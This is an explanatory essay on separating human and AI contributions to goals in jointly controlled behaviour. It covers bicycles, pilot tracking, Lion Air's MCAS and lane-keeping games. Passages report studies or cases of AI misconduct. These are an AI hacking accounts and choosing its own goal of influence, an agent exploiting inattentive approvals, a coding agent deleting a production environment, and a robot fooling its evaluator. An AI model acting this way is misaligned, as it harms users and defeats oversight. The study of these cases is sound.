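# Separating human and AI contributions to goals in jointly controlled behavior

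## The problem: one record of behavior, two sources of goals

When a person and an AI system work on a task together, they often leave a single record, such as a flight path, a car's track along a lane, or a list of changes to a program. Separating the human and AI contributions means inferring from that record what each party was trying to achieve. Engineers face this problem when they design machines that share control with people, as do researchers who train AI systems on human behavior, and courts and regulators after an accident. The methods come mostly from control theory and machine learning, and they rest on assumptions that are easy to miss.

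When someone rides an electric bicycle, the motor adds a push that depends on the pedaling, and the rider feels the help and eases off. The rider and motor form a joint control loop, in which a person and an automated system act on the same task and each reacts to what the other does. Suppose a phone on the handlebars records only the speed, and the trace shows a steady 24 km/h up a hill. Several explanations could fit this trace. The rider may want exactly that speed, the rider may be happy to go slower while the motor's software holds the pace, or the rider may be working hard against a motor that someone has set to save its battery.

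### Three questions about one action

Now suppose the bicycle hits a pedestrian. Whose command, meaning whose push, moved the bicycle forward? Whose goal did the speed serve? Who should answer for the injury: the rider, the manufacturer, or the shop that changed the motor's settings? An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others, though people tend to confuse them. The motor may have supplied most of the push while serving the rider's goal of being on time, and the shop may still be the one at fault because it removed the speed limiter.

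Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran an experiment that separates the questions. Participants read about an AI system that hacks bank accounts. In one version, the user orders the hacking. In another, the user asks only for money, and the AI chooses hacking as the way to get it. In the last version, the AI also chooses the aim, because it has worked out that money would bring it influence. The AI carries out the hacking in every version, so the command that reaches the bank always has the same source, but participants still assigned blame differently. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI's blame averaged 47 when the user ordered the hacking and 74 when the user asked only for money, while the user's fell from 87 to 50.

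Moving the goal from the user to the AI then changed almost nothing (73 for the AI, 49 for the user). These participants seem to have judged by who chose the means. They were lay people, roughly fifty per version, and a court might reason differently. The stories also specified who had decided what, which real records tend to leave out. When people have to infer this, they draw on expectations about roles. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) describes people shifting responsibility from the AI to its human teammate because they expect the AI to have little freedom of its own.

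### What a log contains

A log is any stored record of what happened, in time order, such as speeds, keystrokes or messages. A command channel is a narrower record that contains only one party's orders, before they merge with the other party's. The rider's command channel comes from a force sensor in the pedals, not from the speed trace. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, with or without a new instruction for each one. When a person uses an agent, the person's command channel consists of prompts, approvals and standing instructions, and the agent's consists of its tool calls.

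Regulators have started to rely on such records. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has said that "audit trails tell the real story." Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, takes this to mean that companies will need logs of who authorized a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. Such a log is strong evidence of who commanded the behavior, but it is evidence of goals only to the extent that the authorizing person wrote them down.

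A party's objective is what it is trying to achieve. Where possible, it is written as a cost function, a formula that assigns a number to each way the task could go, with smaller numbers for outcomes the party prefers. Intent, in the sense a court or an investigator would use, is broader. It is the aim with which someone acted, and it can depend on what they knew. Johnson (2026) writes in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant was aware, at the time, of the facts that made the access unauthorized. A cost function fitted to someone's behavior might capture how strongly they pursue money, but it would not include what they knew about the account they accessed.

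A party's planner is the way it turns its objective and beliefs into actions, errors included. Two riders may want the same speed but pedal differently because one of them misjudges hills. The term "planner" comes from *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), which proves that any objective fits any behavior if one assumes nothing about the planner.

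A quantity is identifiable if enough data would leave only one value that fits. If it is not identifiable, recording more data of the same kind will not show which value is correct.

### How much the operator decides

The operator is the person who steers, instructs or configures the system. How much of the operator's thinking ends up in the log depends on the role the system's design gives them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes five such roles and follows one request through all of them, in which a user wants help working out how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT's release. The model and its tools stay the same each time because the essay treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. The last column of the table shows what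 each design would leave in a log.

| Role of the user | How the research task goes | What the log holds of the user's wishes |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans the work and finds the sources and data; the agent suggests searches and summarizes on request | Nearly every decision |
| Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and the two divide the work; the user can take over at any time | Edits, the division of work, takeovers |
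| Consultant | The agent leads and asks the user for preferences and expertise; the user can comment or pause it but cannot take control | Answers and requests for changes |
| Approver | The agent works alone and stops only for a blocker, such as a missing password, or for sign-off on a consequential step | Rules about what needs approval, then a few decisions |
| Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch | The opening request |

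Further down the table, the task still nominally belongs to the user, but there is less evidence of what the user wanted. The approver's row is especially likely to mislead. Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping", in which an inattentive user approves steps without much care, and which an agent whose objective conflicts with the user's could exploit. A logged "yes" is therefore good evidence that the user gave a command, but rather weak evidence that they wanted the result. When the user is an observer, even a log that records every click may contain only one sentence from them.

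"Operator" has two meanings here. In the essay it means the user who does most of the planning, but in the wider sense the person is an operator in all five rows. "Consultant" is more ambiguous, because it can mean that the agent leads or that the person does. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, includes both this scale and another on which the AI is the consultant, a helper that acts only when a human calls on it. Feng and colleagues use "intention" for any impetus to act, in software as well as people, so an agent can have an intention in that sense without anyone having the awareness at issue in the hacking law.

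*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of agents that companies build for themselves, adopts all five of the essay's roles and calls for stricter controls as autonomy rises.

### A worked example

The bicycle is simple enough to work through in full. Put it on a flat road and let x be the gap between its actual speed and a target speed that rider and motor share. Each supplies some steady push that holds the target. Let u_h be whatever the rider (h for human) adds to that steady push and u_a whatever the motor (a for automation) adds. In suitable units, and ignoring small changes in air resistance, the gap changes at the rate

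x' = u_h + u_a

Each party pushes against the gap in proportion to its size:

u_h = −k x and u_a = −a x

The numbers k and a measure how strongly the rider and the motor react. Substituting them gives x' = −(k + a) x, so the gap shrinks exponentially at a rate of k + a, which we can measure from the speed trace. If the rate is 5 per minute, the gap halves about every eight seconds. But only the sum k + a is identifiable from the trace, because a rider with k = 1 and a motor with a = 4 produce exactly the same motion as a rider with k = 4 and a motor with a = 1. A longer recording does not help, because every gust of wind sets off the same combined response.

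If force sensors on the pedals and the motor record each push separately, dividing each extra push by the gap gives k = 1 for the pedals and a = 4 for the motor. The motor therefore does four fifths of the correcting, which settles how command is divided.

It does not settle the goal. For that one needs an assumption about how the rider arrives at k. *Limited Information Shared Control* (2022) describes a common one in control engineering, which is to model a person as someone who minimizes a quadratic cost. Here the rider would minimize the total over time of

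q x² + u_h²

The first term is the rider's annoyance at being off the target speed, and the second is the effort of correcting it. Only the ratio of their weights matters, so effort has weight 1 and the single number q specifies the objective. A rider with a large q cares a lot about staying at the target speed.

If the gap starts at size 1, the total cost works out to (q + k²) / (2(k + a)). A larger k means more effort, which raises the top of the fraction, but it also closes the gap sooner, which raises the bottom. The best compromise is where the derivative with respect to k is zero:

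k² + 2ak − q = 0, and so k = −a + √(a² + q)

With the measured values k = 1 and a = 4, the formula gives q = 1 + 8 = 9 for a rider who knows about the motor and counts on it. Someone who borrows a bicycle with a very quiet motor, and doesn't know the motor is there, chooses k as though a were zero. The formula then reduces to k = √q, so k = 1 means q = 1. The two riders produce identical logs, even with both command channels recorded perfectly, but the first puts nine times as much weight on the speed as the second.

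A rider who expects the motor to react with strength b has q = 1 + 2b, so every value of q from 1 upwards matches the log for some belief about the motor. That range is the solution set, meaning all the objectives that would produce exactly the observed behavior. Errors in the planner add another source of ambiguity. A tired rider who counts on the motor and pushes only half as hard as would suit them best also shows k = 1, though their best choice would have been k = 2 and their q is 20.

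An experiment can distinguish riders with different values of q when more logging cannot. The analyst switches the motor off and tells the rider. A rider with q = 9 should then triple their reaction, to k = 3, while a rider with q = 1 should stay at k = 1. Telling the rider matters because someone who does not notice that the motor is off has no reason to change anything. The test also assumes that the rider still cares as much about the speed as before. The whole analysis treats the motor as a fixed rule. If the motor also adapts to the rider, the analyst has to recover both objectives at once, a problem known as an inverse game.

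### What the person believes about the machine

So anyone who wants to infer a rider's goal from their pedaling first needs to know what the rider thought the motor would do. The same dependence arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare samples of a system's behavior and the system is trained towards what they prefer. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. Someone who prefers the longer road may care about travel time as much as anyone but doubt that the car can drive the cliff road safely.

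Standard models of such preferences do not account for that doubt. One adds up the rewards in the sample the person saw. Another values each action as if the system will behave optimally afterward. Dandekar and colleagues replace the optimal behavior with the behavior the person expects. In a study with human participants, they shifted people's stated preferences by priming them with different beliefs about what the system could do. This is fairly direct evidence that stated preferences reflect both people's goals and their predictions of the system's behavior.

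People can also be wrong about what the machine has already done. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) cites the example of a robot hand that received positive feedback because the human evaluator believed it had grasped a ball, when it was only in front of the ball. The paper proposes treating feedback as a judgment of the behavior the evaluator believes took place. This helps only with a decent model of the evaluator's belief, and even then the theory leaves some ambiguity about what the evaluator values.

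### Why overseers need to know

Correcting the model, retraining the person and assigning liability each require a different answer. If the rider has q = 9, the rider relies on the motor, so weakening it would be a mistake. If the rider has q = 1 and does not know about the motor, the first step is to correct the rider's understanding of the bicycle.

A dispute over an Amazon outage shows why the right fix depends on what was at fault. In December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, went down. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, which relays reporting by the Financial Times, engineers had let the company's coding agent Kiro make changes, and the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment." Amazon rejects that account and blames user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. Its new safeguards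 include mandatory peer review for production access. Peer review is a sensible fix if the fault lay in who had access to what, but if the agent's judgment was at fault, it adds a human check without improving that judgment.

Liability may not depend on whose goal an agent was serving. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that it is still unclear in the United States whether the company that built a model or the business that used it would be to blame for a rogue agent. A draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Under such a rule, a victim could win without anyone establishing whose goal the agent served, but a prosecutor under the hacking law would still have to prove what a particular person knew.

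## A pilot and an automatic flight system

The bicycle example required measuring how strongly the rider reacts to a gap in speed. Engineers have taken such measurements since the Second World War, when the electrical engineer Arnold Tustin studied how gunners in Britain steered a power-driven gun. Tustin hoped to find a roughly linear law relating the gunner's movements to the aiming error. There was reason to doubt that such a law existed. *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (McRuer and Krendel, 1974) quotes an older aeronautical report, which warned that a pilot who moved to another aircraft "would subconsciously, if not intentionally, change his methods". Pilots do change their methods, but in a regular way that becomes apparent when one describes the pilot and the aircraft together.

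### The tracking task

In the standard experiment, a person watches a marker on a screen and uses a small stick to keep it on a fixed line. The experimenter adds an unpredictable drift, called the forcing signal, that keeps the marker moving. The screen shows only the error, which is the distance between the marker and the line. A simulated machine determines how the marker responds to the stick, and the experimenter can swap it for another without changing the instruction.

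Three simple machines cover much of the range. In control notation, dividing by s means adding up a signal over time, and the constant K sets the machine's sensitivity.

- K: the marker's displacement is proportional to the stick's.
- K/s: the stick sets the marker's speed, much as a steering wheel sets how fast a car's heading changes.
- K/s²: the stick sets the marker's acceleration, as when someone turns a spacecraft that has no damping.

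McRuer and Krendel show recordings for each. With K/s, a professional instructor pilot moved the stick in almost exact proportion to the error, 0.14 seconds late. With K/s², the same pilot's stick movements instead followed the rate at which the error was changing, 0.43 seconds late. With K, a relatively untrained non-pilot moved the stick in line with the running total of past error, 0.18 seconds late.

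### The crossover model

One formula covers all three cases. Duane McRuer and colleagues developed it from such experiments and called it the crossover model:

Y_p Y_c ≈ ω_c e^(−jωτ) / (jω)

Y_p describes the operator (p for pilot). For each frequency ω, it gives the size and timing of the stick movement that a unit of error produces. Y_c describes the machine in the same way, giving the marker movement that a unit of stick movement produces. Their product describes one trip around the loop, from an error on the screen to the marker movement that corrects it.

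On the right, dividing by jω means that corrections accumulate over time. Here j is the imaginary unit, which engineers use to track timing. The factor e^(−jωτ) is a pure delay of τ seconds, which covers seeing, deciding and moving. The product has size 1 at the crossover frequency ω_c. Together, the person and machine cancel most drift much slower than ω_c but can do little about much faster drift.

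Without the forcing signal, the formula amounts to an equation for the error e over time:

e'(t) = −ω_c e(t − τ)

Apart from the delay, this is the bicycle equation with ω_c in place of k + a, so ω_c is a property of the whole loop. Dividing the formula by Y_c isolates the operator's response and gives the three behaviors in the recordings. If the machine is K/s, the division cancels the jω and leaves a proportional response. If it is K, the operator has to accumulate the error, and if it is K/s², the operator has to react to the error's rate of change.

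*Human Pilot Dynamics in Compensatory Systems* (McRuer, Graham and colleagues, 1965) describes the main experiments done to test and extend this kind of model. The last column of the table gives the values that McRuer and Krendel report from fits to those data, for drift with frequencies up to 2.5 radians per second.

| Machine | What the stick follows | Delay in one subject's recording | Fitted crossover frequency and delay |
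|---|---|---|---|
| K | Running total of the error | 0.18 s (untrained subject) | No fit given |
| K/s | The error itself | 0.14 s (instructor pilot) | 4.75 rad/s, 0.18 s |
| K/s² | Rate of change of the error | 0.43 s (instructor pilot) | 3.25 rad/s, 0.33 s |

The two columns of delays differ because the recordings come from single runs, matched by eye, while the fits use frequency analysis. In both columns, the operator's delay is longer with K/s². The operator must also respond more gently, because a loop of this form oscillates without dying down once ω_c times τ reaches π/2, or about 1.57. An operator who kept the crossover frequency of 4.75 with a delay of 0.33 seconds would be almost exactly at that limit. The fitted operator has a crossover frequency of 3.25, which gives a product of 1.07.

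The pattern has held up well. McRuer and Krendel compare several investigators' results for the same machines and find them remarkably consistent, tracing most differences to the drift signal or the stick. *Manual Control Cybernetics* (Mulder, Pool and colleagues, 2017), a review from Delft University of Technology and its partners, still treats the crossover model as the field's central regularity. *Embodied Supervision* (2024) takes a crossover frequency of 4.3 radians per second and a delay of 0.14 seconds from earlier tables for its simulations.

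### One goal, several behaviors

Throughout these experiments, the operator's goal was to keep the marker on the line. With K/s², an accelerating marker overshoots unless the operator starts braking it early, so an operator who wants it centered has to watch its speed and mostly reacts to its movement. Someone who saw only the stick and the error could mistake this response to the machine's dynamics for a wish to keep the marker still wherever it is.

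Different stick movements can also produce the same trace on the screen. If the experimenter doubles the machine's sensitivity K, a practiced operator halves the response, so ω_c and the error trace stay the same. An analyst therefore needs to know how the machine behaves before inferring the person's goal from the trace, and even then relies heavily on the experimenter's instruction. The analyst knows from that instruction what the person was trying to do, and only has to measure the response. Inferring a cost function from a response is harder, and that problem arises in shared steering.

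Some of the operator's behavior carries little information about the goal. McRuer and Krendel found that pilots depart from the model in consistent, individual ways at low frequencies, where the departures hardly affect performance. They describe this as personal "style". Two pilots with the same goal may differ in this way for years without either making noticeably larger errors.

The model also covers only a narrow situation. Mulder and colleagues complain that their field has studied the exception in manual control, since drivers and pilots can usually see where they need to go and don't have to wait for an error. A later paper, *Manual Control with Pursuit Displays* (Mulder, Pool and colleagues, 2019), restricts the crossover model to screens that show only the error. A person who can see the target separately has many more strategies available. If the future path is visible too, as on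 a road, countless ways of weighing the next few seconds of it would produce the same steering.

People also change how they control the machine during a recording. In *Dual Extended Kalman Filter for the Identification of Time-Varying Human Manual Control*, Popovici, Zaal and Pool continuously updated their estimates of the operator's response and tracked these changes in both simulated and experimental data. But before adapting to a change in the machine, the person has to notice it. *Predicting Human Detection of Changes in Controlled Element Dynamics in Manual Control* models this detection as a comparison between the response the person expects and the one that occurs, using simulated runs in which the machine's dynamics change from K/s to K/s². Until the mismatch is large enough to notice, the person presumably controls the machine as if it had not changed.

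### Why the obvious estimate fails

To measure Y_p, it seems enough to record the error and the stick and divide one by the other. In a closed loop this can go badly wrong, because the error causes the stick movement and the stick movement also causes the error. Let r be the forcing signal, c the stick movement and e the error. The screen shows the forcing signal minus whatever the machine has done:

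e = r − Y_c c

If r = 0, then c / e = −1/Y_c

The second line contains nothing about the operator. Even with no outside drift, the loop moves a little because people are never perfectly steady. McRuer and Krendel call this unsteadiness in the operator's output the remnant. An analyst who divides stick by error in such a recording gets the negative inverse of the machine, regardless of the operator's skill.

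For K/s with K = 1, the stick sets the marker's speed, so the error's rate of change is minus the stick's value. The analyst will find a perfect relationship between the two and might mistakenly report that the operator reacts to speed in the wrong direction, when the relationship comes from how the machine works.

Real recordings usually fall somewhere in between. Suppose that the forcing signal has power R at some frequency, that the remnant has power N, and that the two are unrelated. The usual estimate, which divides the shared variation of error and stick by the variation of the error, then works out to

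w Y_p + (1 − w)(−1/Y_c), where w = R / (R + |Y_c|² N)

The result is a weighted average of the operator and the inverted machine. A longer recording makes the average more precise but doesn't change w, so the estimate converges to the wrong value. McRuer and Krendel call this perhaps the most common pitfall in the practical use of these methods.

Control engineers have the same problem in factories, where a controller is usually running while they try to measure the process it controls. According to teaching material from Linköping University, several standard methods, including spectral and correlation analysis, give biased estimates when engineers apply them to closed-loop data as if there were no feedback. In the university's lecture example, even a model of the correct order is biased.

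### A known disturbance

The remedy is excitation, an outside disturbance that is independent of the operator. Including the remnant n, the operator's output is c = Y_p e + n. Combining this with the equation for the screen gives the parts of the two recordings that follow the forcing signal:

part of e: r / (1 + Y_p Y_c)

part of c: Y_p r / (1 + Y_p Y_c)

Dividing the second by the first leaves Y_p. The remnant averages out because it is unrelated to r. Engineers call this a joint input-output approach, since it treats both the error and the stick as responses to the forcing signal. Anderson and Gevers note that a joint method identifies the feedback as well as the plant, and that in most practical cases nobody needs the feedback. Here we want to identify the feedback because it is the pilot.

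For the forcing signal, McRuer and Krendel recommend a sum of sine waves, each of which completes a whole number of cycles during the run. The analyst then knows exactly which frequencies went in and can measure the operator's response at those frequencies, while activity at other frequencies belongs mostly to the remnant. With enough waves (one widely used signal had ten), the drift looks random. An operator who recognized a pattern would start to anticipate it, and the experiment would then measure a different skill.

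### Two controllers in parallel

Now let an automatic system act on the same machine. If Y_h describes the human's reaction to the error and Y_a the automation's, their combined command is

c = (Y_h + Y_a) e

plus whatever noise each adds. As with the bicycle's k + a, even a good forcing signal reveals only the sum, Y_h + Y_a.

A separate force sensor for each party solves this, provided that an independent disturbance also excites the loop. If the person's own unsteadiness is the only thing moving the loop, dividing the person's measured command by the error gives −1/Y_c − Y_a. That expression describes the machine (Y_c) and the automation (Y_a) but not how the person reacts, even though the sensor recorded only the person.

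Where separate sensors are impossible, a second disturbance can replace them. The experimenter might add a known signal d to the error that the automation reads, without showing it to the person. The part of the combined command that follows d is then

Y_a d / (1 + Y_c (Y_h + Y_a))

The first forcing signal already gives the sum of Y_h and Y_a, so the analyst can solve for Y_a and subtract it from the sum to get Y_h. This works only if the two signals are independent and the second reaches only one party directly.

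Wasicko, McRuer and Magdaleno (1966) faced the same difficulty with a single person in *Human Pilot Dynamic Response in Single-Loop Systems with Compensatory and Pursuit Displays*. Their subject could see the target and the marker separately and might react differently to each. Separating the two reactions takes at least two independent inputs, but adding an input changes the task and so may change how the person behaves. Wasicko and colleagues instead compared overall performance and one combined response across the two kinds of display. Mulder and colleagues point out that someone who sees the target, marker and error could in principle react to all three, but no experiment of this kind can separate three reactions, because the error is just the difference between the target and the marker.

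Recorded commands also help human observers. *Embodied Supervision* shows in simulation that an observer can make better estimates when a display includes the command signal. Aircraft already record these commands in the flight data recorder.

### Lion Air flight 610

On October 29, 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX 8 operated by Lion Air crashed into the sea shortly after takeoff from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board, according to the Aviation Safety Network. The pilots and flight software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) had both been moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Adjusting the stabilizer, or trimming, relieves the pilot of constantly pulling or pushing on the control column. The pilots could trim with switches, and MCAS could trim the nose downward when a sensor reading indicated that the main wings were meeting the air at too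 steep an angle.

The sensor's readings were wrong. AirInsight, an aviation news site, counts 26 MCAS activations during the flight. The case study on Code7700, a site for professional pilots, says the crew countered nose-down trim with nose-up trim, apparently without trying to disable the automatic system. The flight recorder recorded pilot trim and automatic trim separately. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), includes a diagram of the flight that shows the MCAS movements on a separate line.

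Because the recorded commands were in separate channels, investigators could attribute the nose-down ones to MCAS and the opposing ones to the crew without a forcing signal or a model of the pilot. The stabilizer's position alone would have shown only that it moved back and forth and ended up too far nose-down.

The goals were also hardly in doubt, though the recorder data did little to establish them. The pilots' goal of staying in the air was obvious without fitting a cost function. Fitting one to MCAS's commands would be misleading, because it would suggest that the system's goal was to push the nose down. The software was following a rule meant to stop the nose from rising too far, and it applied that rule to a false reading. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that KNKT criticized the reliance on a single sensor.

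The trim channel would look much the same whether the pilots believed that the trim had failed but did not know how to stop it, felt a heavy nose without realizing that the stabilizer was moving by itself, or worked out the problem and then lost track of it among the other warnings. In all three cases they would have pressed the nose-up switch, so the channel shows little about what they understood. KNKT concluded that the malfunction led to interactions "which the flight crew did not understand or know how to resolve". It had evidence beyond the trim record, including the cockpit voice recorder, and AirlineRatings reports that Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS.

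Fortune (2018) reported that another crew had met an identical set of failures on the same aircraft's previous flight and landed safely, and that the accident crew had kept control for about ten minutes before the final plunge. Roger Cox, a retired investigator with the US National Transportation Safety Board, wanted to know why the earlier crew coped and the accident crew could not. Part of the answer is that the earlier captain switched off the automatic trim, which removed one of the two controllers. According to AirInsight, the accident crew apparently did not know about the previous night's nose-down commands.

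In the tracking task, one goal produced different behavior because the machine changed. Here the machine and its fault were the same, and surely the goal was too, but the crews acted differently. The earlier captain may not have understood the fault. Someone who had never heard of MCAS could have turned off the automatic trim simply because it was misbehaving.

Boeing's engineers had also used a model of the pilot. Following guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, they assumed that a crew would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds. AirlineRatings reports that the Lion Air pilots took longer and that KNKT judged the assumptions about crew response to be incorrect. The delays of a few tenths of a second in the tracking experiments do not support the three-second assumption, because the participants were practiced, knew which machine they were controlling,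 and were waiting for it to drift.

KNKT's report does not address who should be held responsible for the crash. It states that its recommendations are in no case intended to imply blame or liability.

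## A driver and a lane-keeping system on one steering wheel

In the tracking experiments, the analyst knew the pilot's goal and had to measure the pilot's response. With a lane-keeping system, the driver's and the system's goals tend to be harder to work out than their responses. The system's motor turns the steering wheel when the car drifts, while the driver holds the wheel and steers too. Sensors can record the torque (twisting force) that each applies, and if bends and gusts require enough steering, an analyst can work out how strongly each reacts.

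### Steering as a game

Engineers often model this situation as a differential game, in which several players act continuously on a system whose motion follows differential equations. Each player has its own quadratic cost function, like the rider's in the bicycle example, and chooses a feedback rule that turns the car's current state into a torque. The numbers in such a rule are called gains. A driver with a gain of 2 on lane error applies two newton-meters of torque for every meter the car is from the center of the lane.

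The two rules form a Nash equilibrium if neither player could lower its own cost by changing only its own rule. The rider who knew about the motor and counted on it had chosen a best response in this sense, and in an equilibrium both players have done so. They may want different things, and both may do badly, but each must be right about how the other reacts. An analyst who assumes equilibrium is therefore also assuming that the driver has correct beliefs about how the automation reacts.

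Some evidence supports the assumption. Varga (2024), in *Toward Adaptive Cooperation*, relies on a 2009 study by Braun, Ortega and Wolpert in which physical interactions between people led to a Nash equilibrium.

The forward problem is to calculate the gains from known costs. The inverse problem is to find every pair of costs for which the observed gains are an equilibrium.

### From gains to costs

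Researchers already knew that they could recover only the ratios between a player's weights, as with the bicycle rider. Inga, Bischoff and colleagues (2019) showed in *Solution Sets for Inverse Non-Cooperative Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* that the ambiguity can be much greater, and gave a way to find all the solutions.

Their method first estimates each player's gains from the recorded motion and torques by least squares. It then puts these gains into the equilibrium conditions, called coupled Riccati equations. With the gains known, the equations are linear in the weights of the cost functions, and standard algebra gives the complete solution set. Solving for the gains when the costs are known is harder, because the unknowns multiply each other.

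The size of the set depends on which cost functions the analyst allows. Inga and colleagues prove that there are always infinitely many solutions if any product of two state variables, such as position times speed, may carry a weight. The solution is sometimes unique apart from its scale if the cost function is diagonal, meaning that only squares of state variables may carry weights.

In their example, two players jointly control an object's acceleration, like the K/s² machine in the tracking task. The first player's true weights are 1 on position, 2 on speed and 1 on its own effort. The method returns 0.4083, 0.8165 and 0.4083, which are in the same proportions. It works here because each player has only three unknown weights and the gains supply two equations. The analyst also knows that neither player's cost includes the other's effort.

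Other work changes what the players and the analyst are assumed to know. In *Inverse open-loop noncooperative differential games and inverse optimal control*, Molloy, Inga and colleagues study players who commit to a plan at the start instead of reacting as they go, and give conditions under which the costs are unique. They compare these conditions to persistent excitation, the requirement that a recording contain enough varied movement. *Inverse linear-quadratic nonzero-sum differential games* (2023) includes a version that does not need a model of the system. Its algorithms return an equivalent game, meaning costs that would produce the same behavior but are not necessarily the players' actual costs.

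### Eight unknowns and two equations

Kumar and Reddy (2026), in *Solution Sets for Inverse Infinite-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Descriptor Differential Games*, extend the 2019 method to systems with a rigid physical constraint. Their example is a simulated car traveling at 20 meters per second, or 72 km/h. Let y be its distance from the center of the lane, ψ its heading error (the angle between the car and the lane) and δ the steering angle. The driver's torque is u_h and the automation's is u_a. The car follows

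y' = 20ψ

ψ' = (20/2.7) δ

δ = (u_h + u_a) / 10

The third line is the constraint. The steering angle follows the combined torque immediately, with no movement of its own.

Because this is a simulation, the true costs are known. The driver minimizes the total over time of

y² + 0.5ψ² + 0.1δ² + 2u_h² + 0.5u_a²

and the automation minimizes the total of

3y² + 2ψ² + 0.1δ² + u_h² + 0.5u_a²

So each party's cost includes the other's torque as well as its own. A driver might well have such a term, since a wheel that keeps tugging at one's hands is unpleasant. In equilibrium, the two rules are approximately

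u_h = −0.35y − 2.00ψ

u_a = −2.16y − 9.53ψ

The automation does well over four fifths of the correcting.

Suppose an analyst knows these rules and the equations of motion but not the costs. Each party has eight unknown weights: three on the squares of y, ψ and δ, three on their products, and two on the torques. Because the constraint fixes δ, only y and ψ vary independently, and each party's single torque gives at most one equation for each of these two variables. With eight unknowns and at most two equations, each party has a family of possible costs with at least six dimensions. Without the constraint, each torque could give three equations, so the constraint makes the goals harder to identify.

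Kumar and Reddy tried to narrow the family by allowing only diagonal cost matrices. This leaves five unknowns for each party, but there are still two equations. The table compares one solution with the true costs.

| Weight on | Driver, true | Driver, fitted | Automation, true | Automation, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane error (y²) | 1.0 | 0.308 | 3.0 | 0.152 |
| Heading error (ψ²) | 0.5 | 0.801 | 2.0 | −1.355 |
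| Steering angle (δ²) | 0.1 | −0.991 | 0.1 | 0.801 |
| Own torque | 2.0 | 0.967 | 0.5 | 0.007 |
| Other party's torque | 0.5 | 0.237 | 1.0 | 0.340 |

Kumar and Reddy report that the fitted costs reproduce the observed behavior exactly, but the automation's fitted heading weight is −1.355, while the true weight is +2.0. Taken literally, the negative weight means that the lane-keeping system's cost falls as the car points further away from the lane. They call the fitted costs structurally similar to the true ones. That is a fair description of their diagonal form, but the fitted costs would be a poor guide to what the system's engineers had intended.

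A fit without the diagonal restriction produced costs with two equilibria, only one of which matches the observed steering. In the other, the driver reacts to heading error more than three times as strongly, and the automation pushes the heading slightly the wrong way. So even a cost function that explains the observed steering may not predict how the driver and the automation would divide the steering another time.

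### How concern for the other's effort hides the goal

Part of this freedom is easy to see by hand. Give the driver's own torque a weight of 1, and let r be the driver's weight on the automation's torque. Leave out the steering-angle term, which makes little difference with the true weights. If k₁ and k₂ are the driver's gains on lane and heading error, and a₁ and a₂ are the automation's, the driver's rule is a best response when

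q₁ + r a₁² = k₁² + 2a₁k₁

q₂ + r a₂² = k₂² + 2a₂k₂ − 54k₁

Here q₁ and q₂ are the driver's weights on lane and heading error. The first line is the bicycle formula with an extra term, r a₁², and the 54 comes from the dimensions of the car and its steering. Entering the gains gives

q₁ = 1.66 − 4.68r

q₂ = 22.9 − 90.7r

| Weight on the automation's torque (r) | Lane weight (q₁) | Heading weight (q₂) |
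|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 22.9 |
| 0.25 (the true value on this scale) | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | −0.68 | −22.4 |

All three drivers would steer the same way with this automation. It pushes hard on the wheel whenever the car is off course, so a driver who dislikes being pushed has a second reason to stay on course. The stronger an analyst assumes this dislike to be, the less the driver has to care about the lane to steer the same way.

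Setting r to zero, which assumes that drivers don't care how hard the motor works, makes the answer unique apart from scale, as in the 2019 example. But the resulting heading weight is about ninety times its true value. Requiring the weights to be nonnegative, as Varga does, is safer. It would exclude the last row here and the diagonal fit above, but any heading weight between 0 and 22.9 would still match the driver's gains.

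### When the model of the car is wrong

The calculations so far assume that the analyst has the right equations of motion. Kumar and Reddy also applied the 2019 method with the wrong equations, in which the steering angle had dynamics of its own and lagged slightly behind the torque. The resulting costs did not satisfy the equilibrium conditions for the real car. When they solved the game with those costs, they found four equilibria, none of which reproduced the observed steering.

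The error in the model distorted the estimated preferences. In the fitted cost functions, the automation's weight on the steering angle is −3.14 instead of 0.1, as if someone had built it to seek large steering angles. In the real car, the steering mechanism makes the angle follow the torque immediately. The wrong model lacks this mechanism, and the fit can compensate only by adjusting the weights.

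The analyst could detect this mistake by simulating the fitted game and seeing that it failed. The diagonal fit, however, passes the same check even though its heading weight has the wrong sign.

### What the automation's code would reveal

Unlike a driver, a lane-keeping system runs on software that an investigator may be able to read. Suppose the code contains the automation's true cost function, with its weights of 3.0 and 2.0. Knowing one party's goals would seem to narrow down the other's.

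For a fixed record with both torques measured, the costs that fit the driver do not depend on which cost is assigned to the automation. The driver's two equations contain the automation's gains, a₁ and a₂, but none of its weights, because the driver responds to what the automation does, whatever the reason for it. The complete solution set is therefore a product, in which every cost that fits the driver can be paired with every cost that fits the automation. Kumar and Reddy call such a set rectangular and point out that an analyst can work out each party's costs separately.

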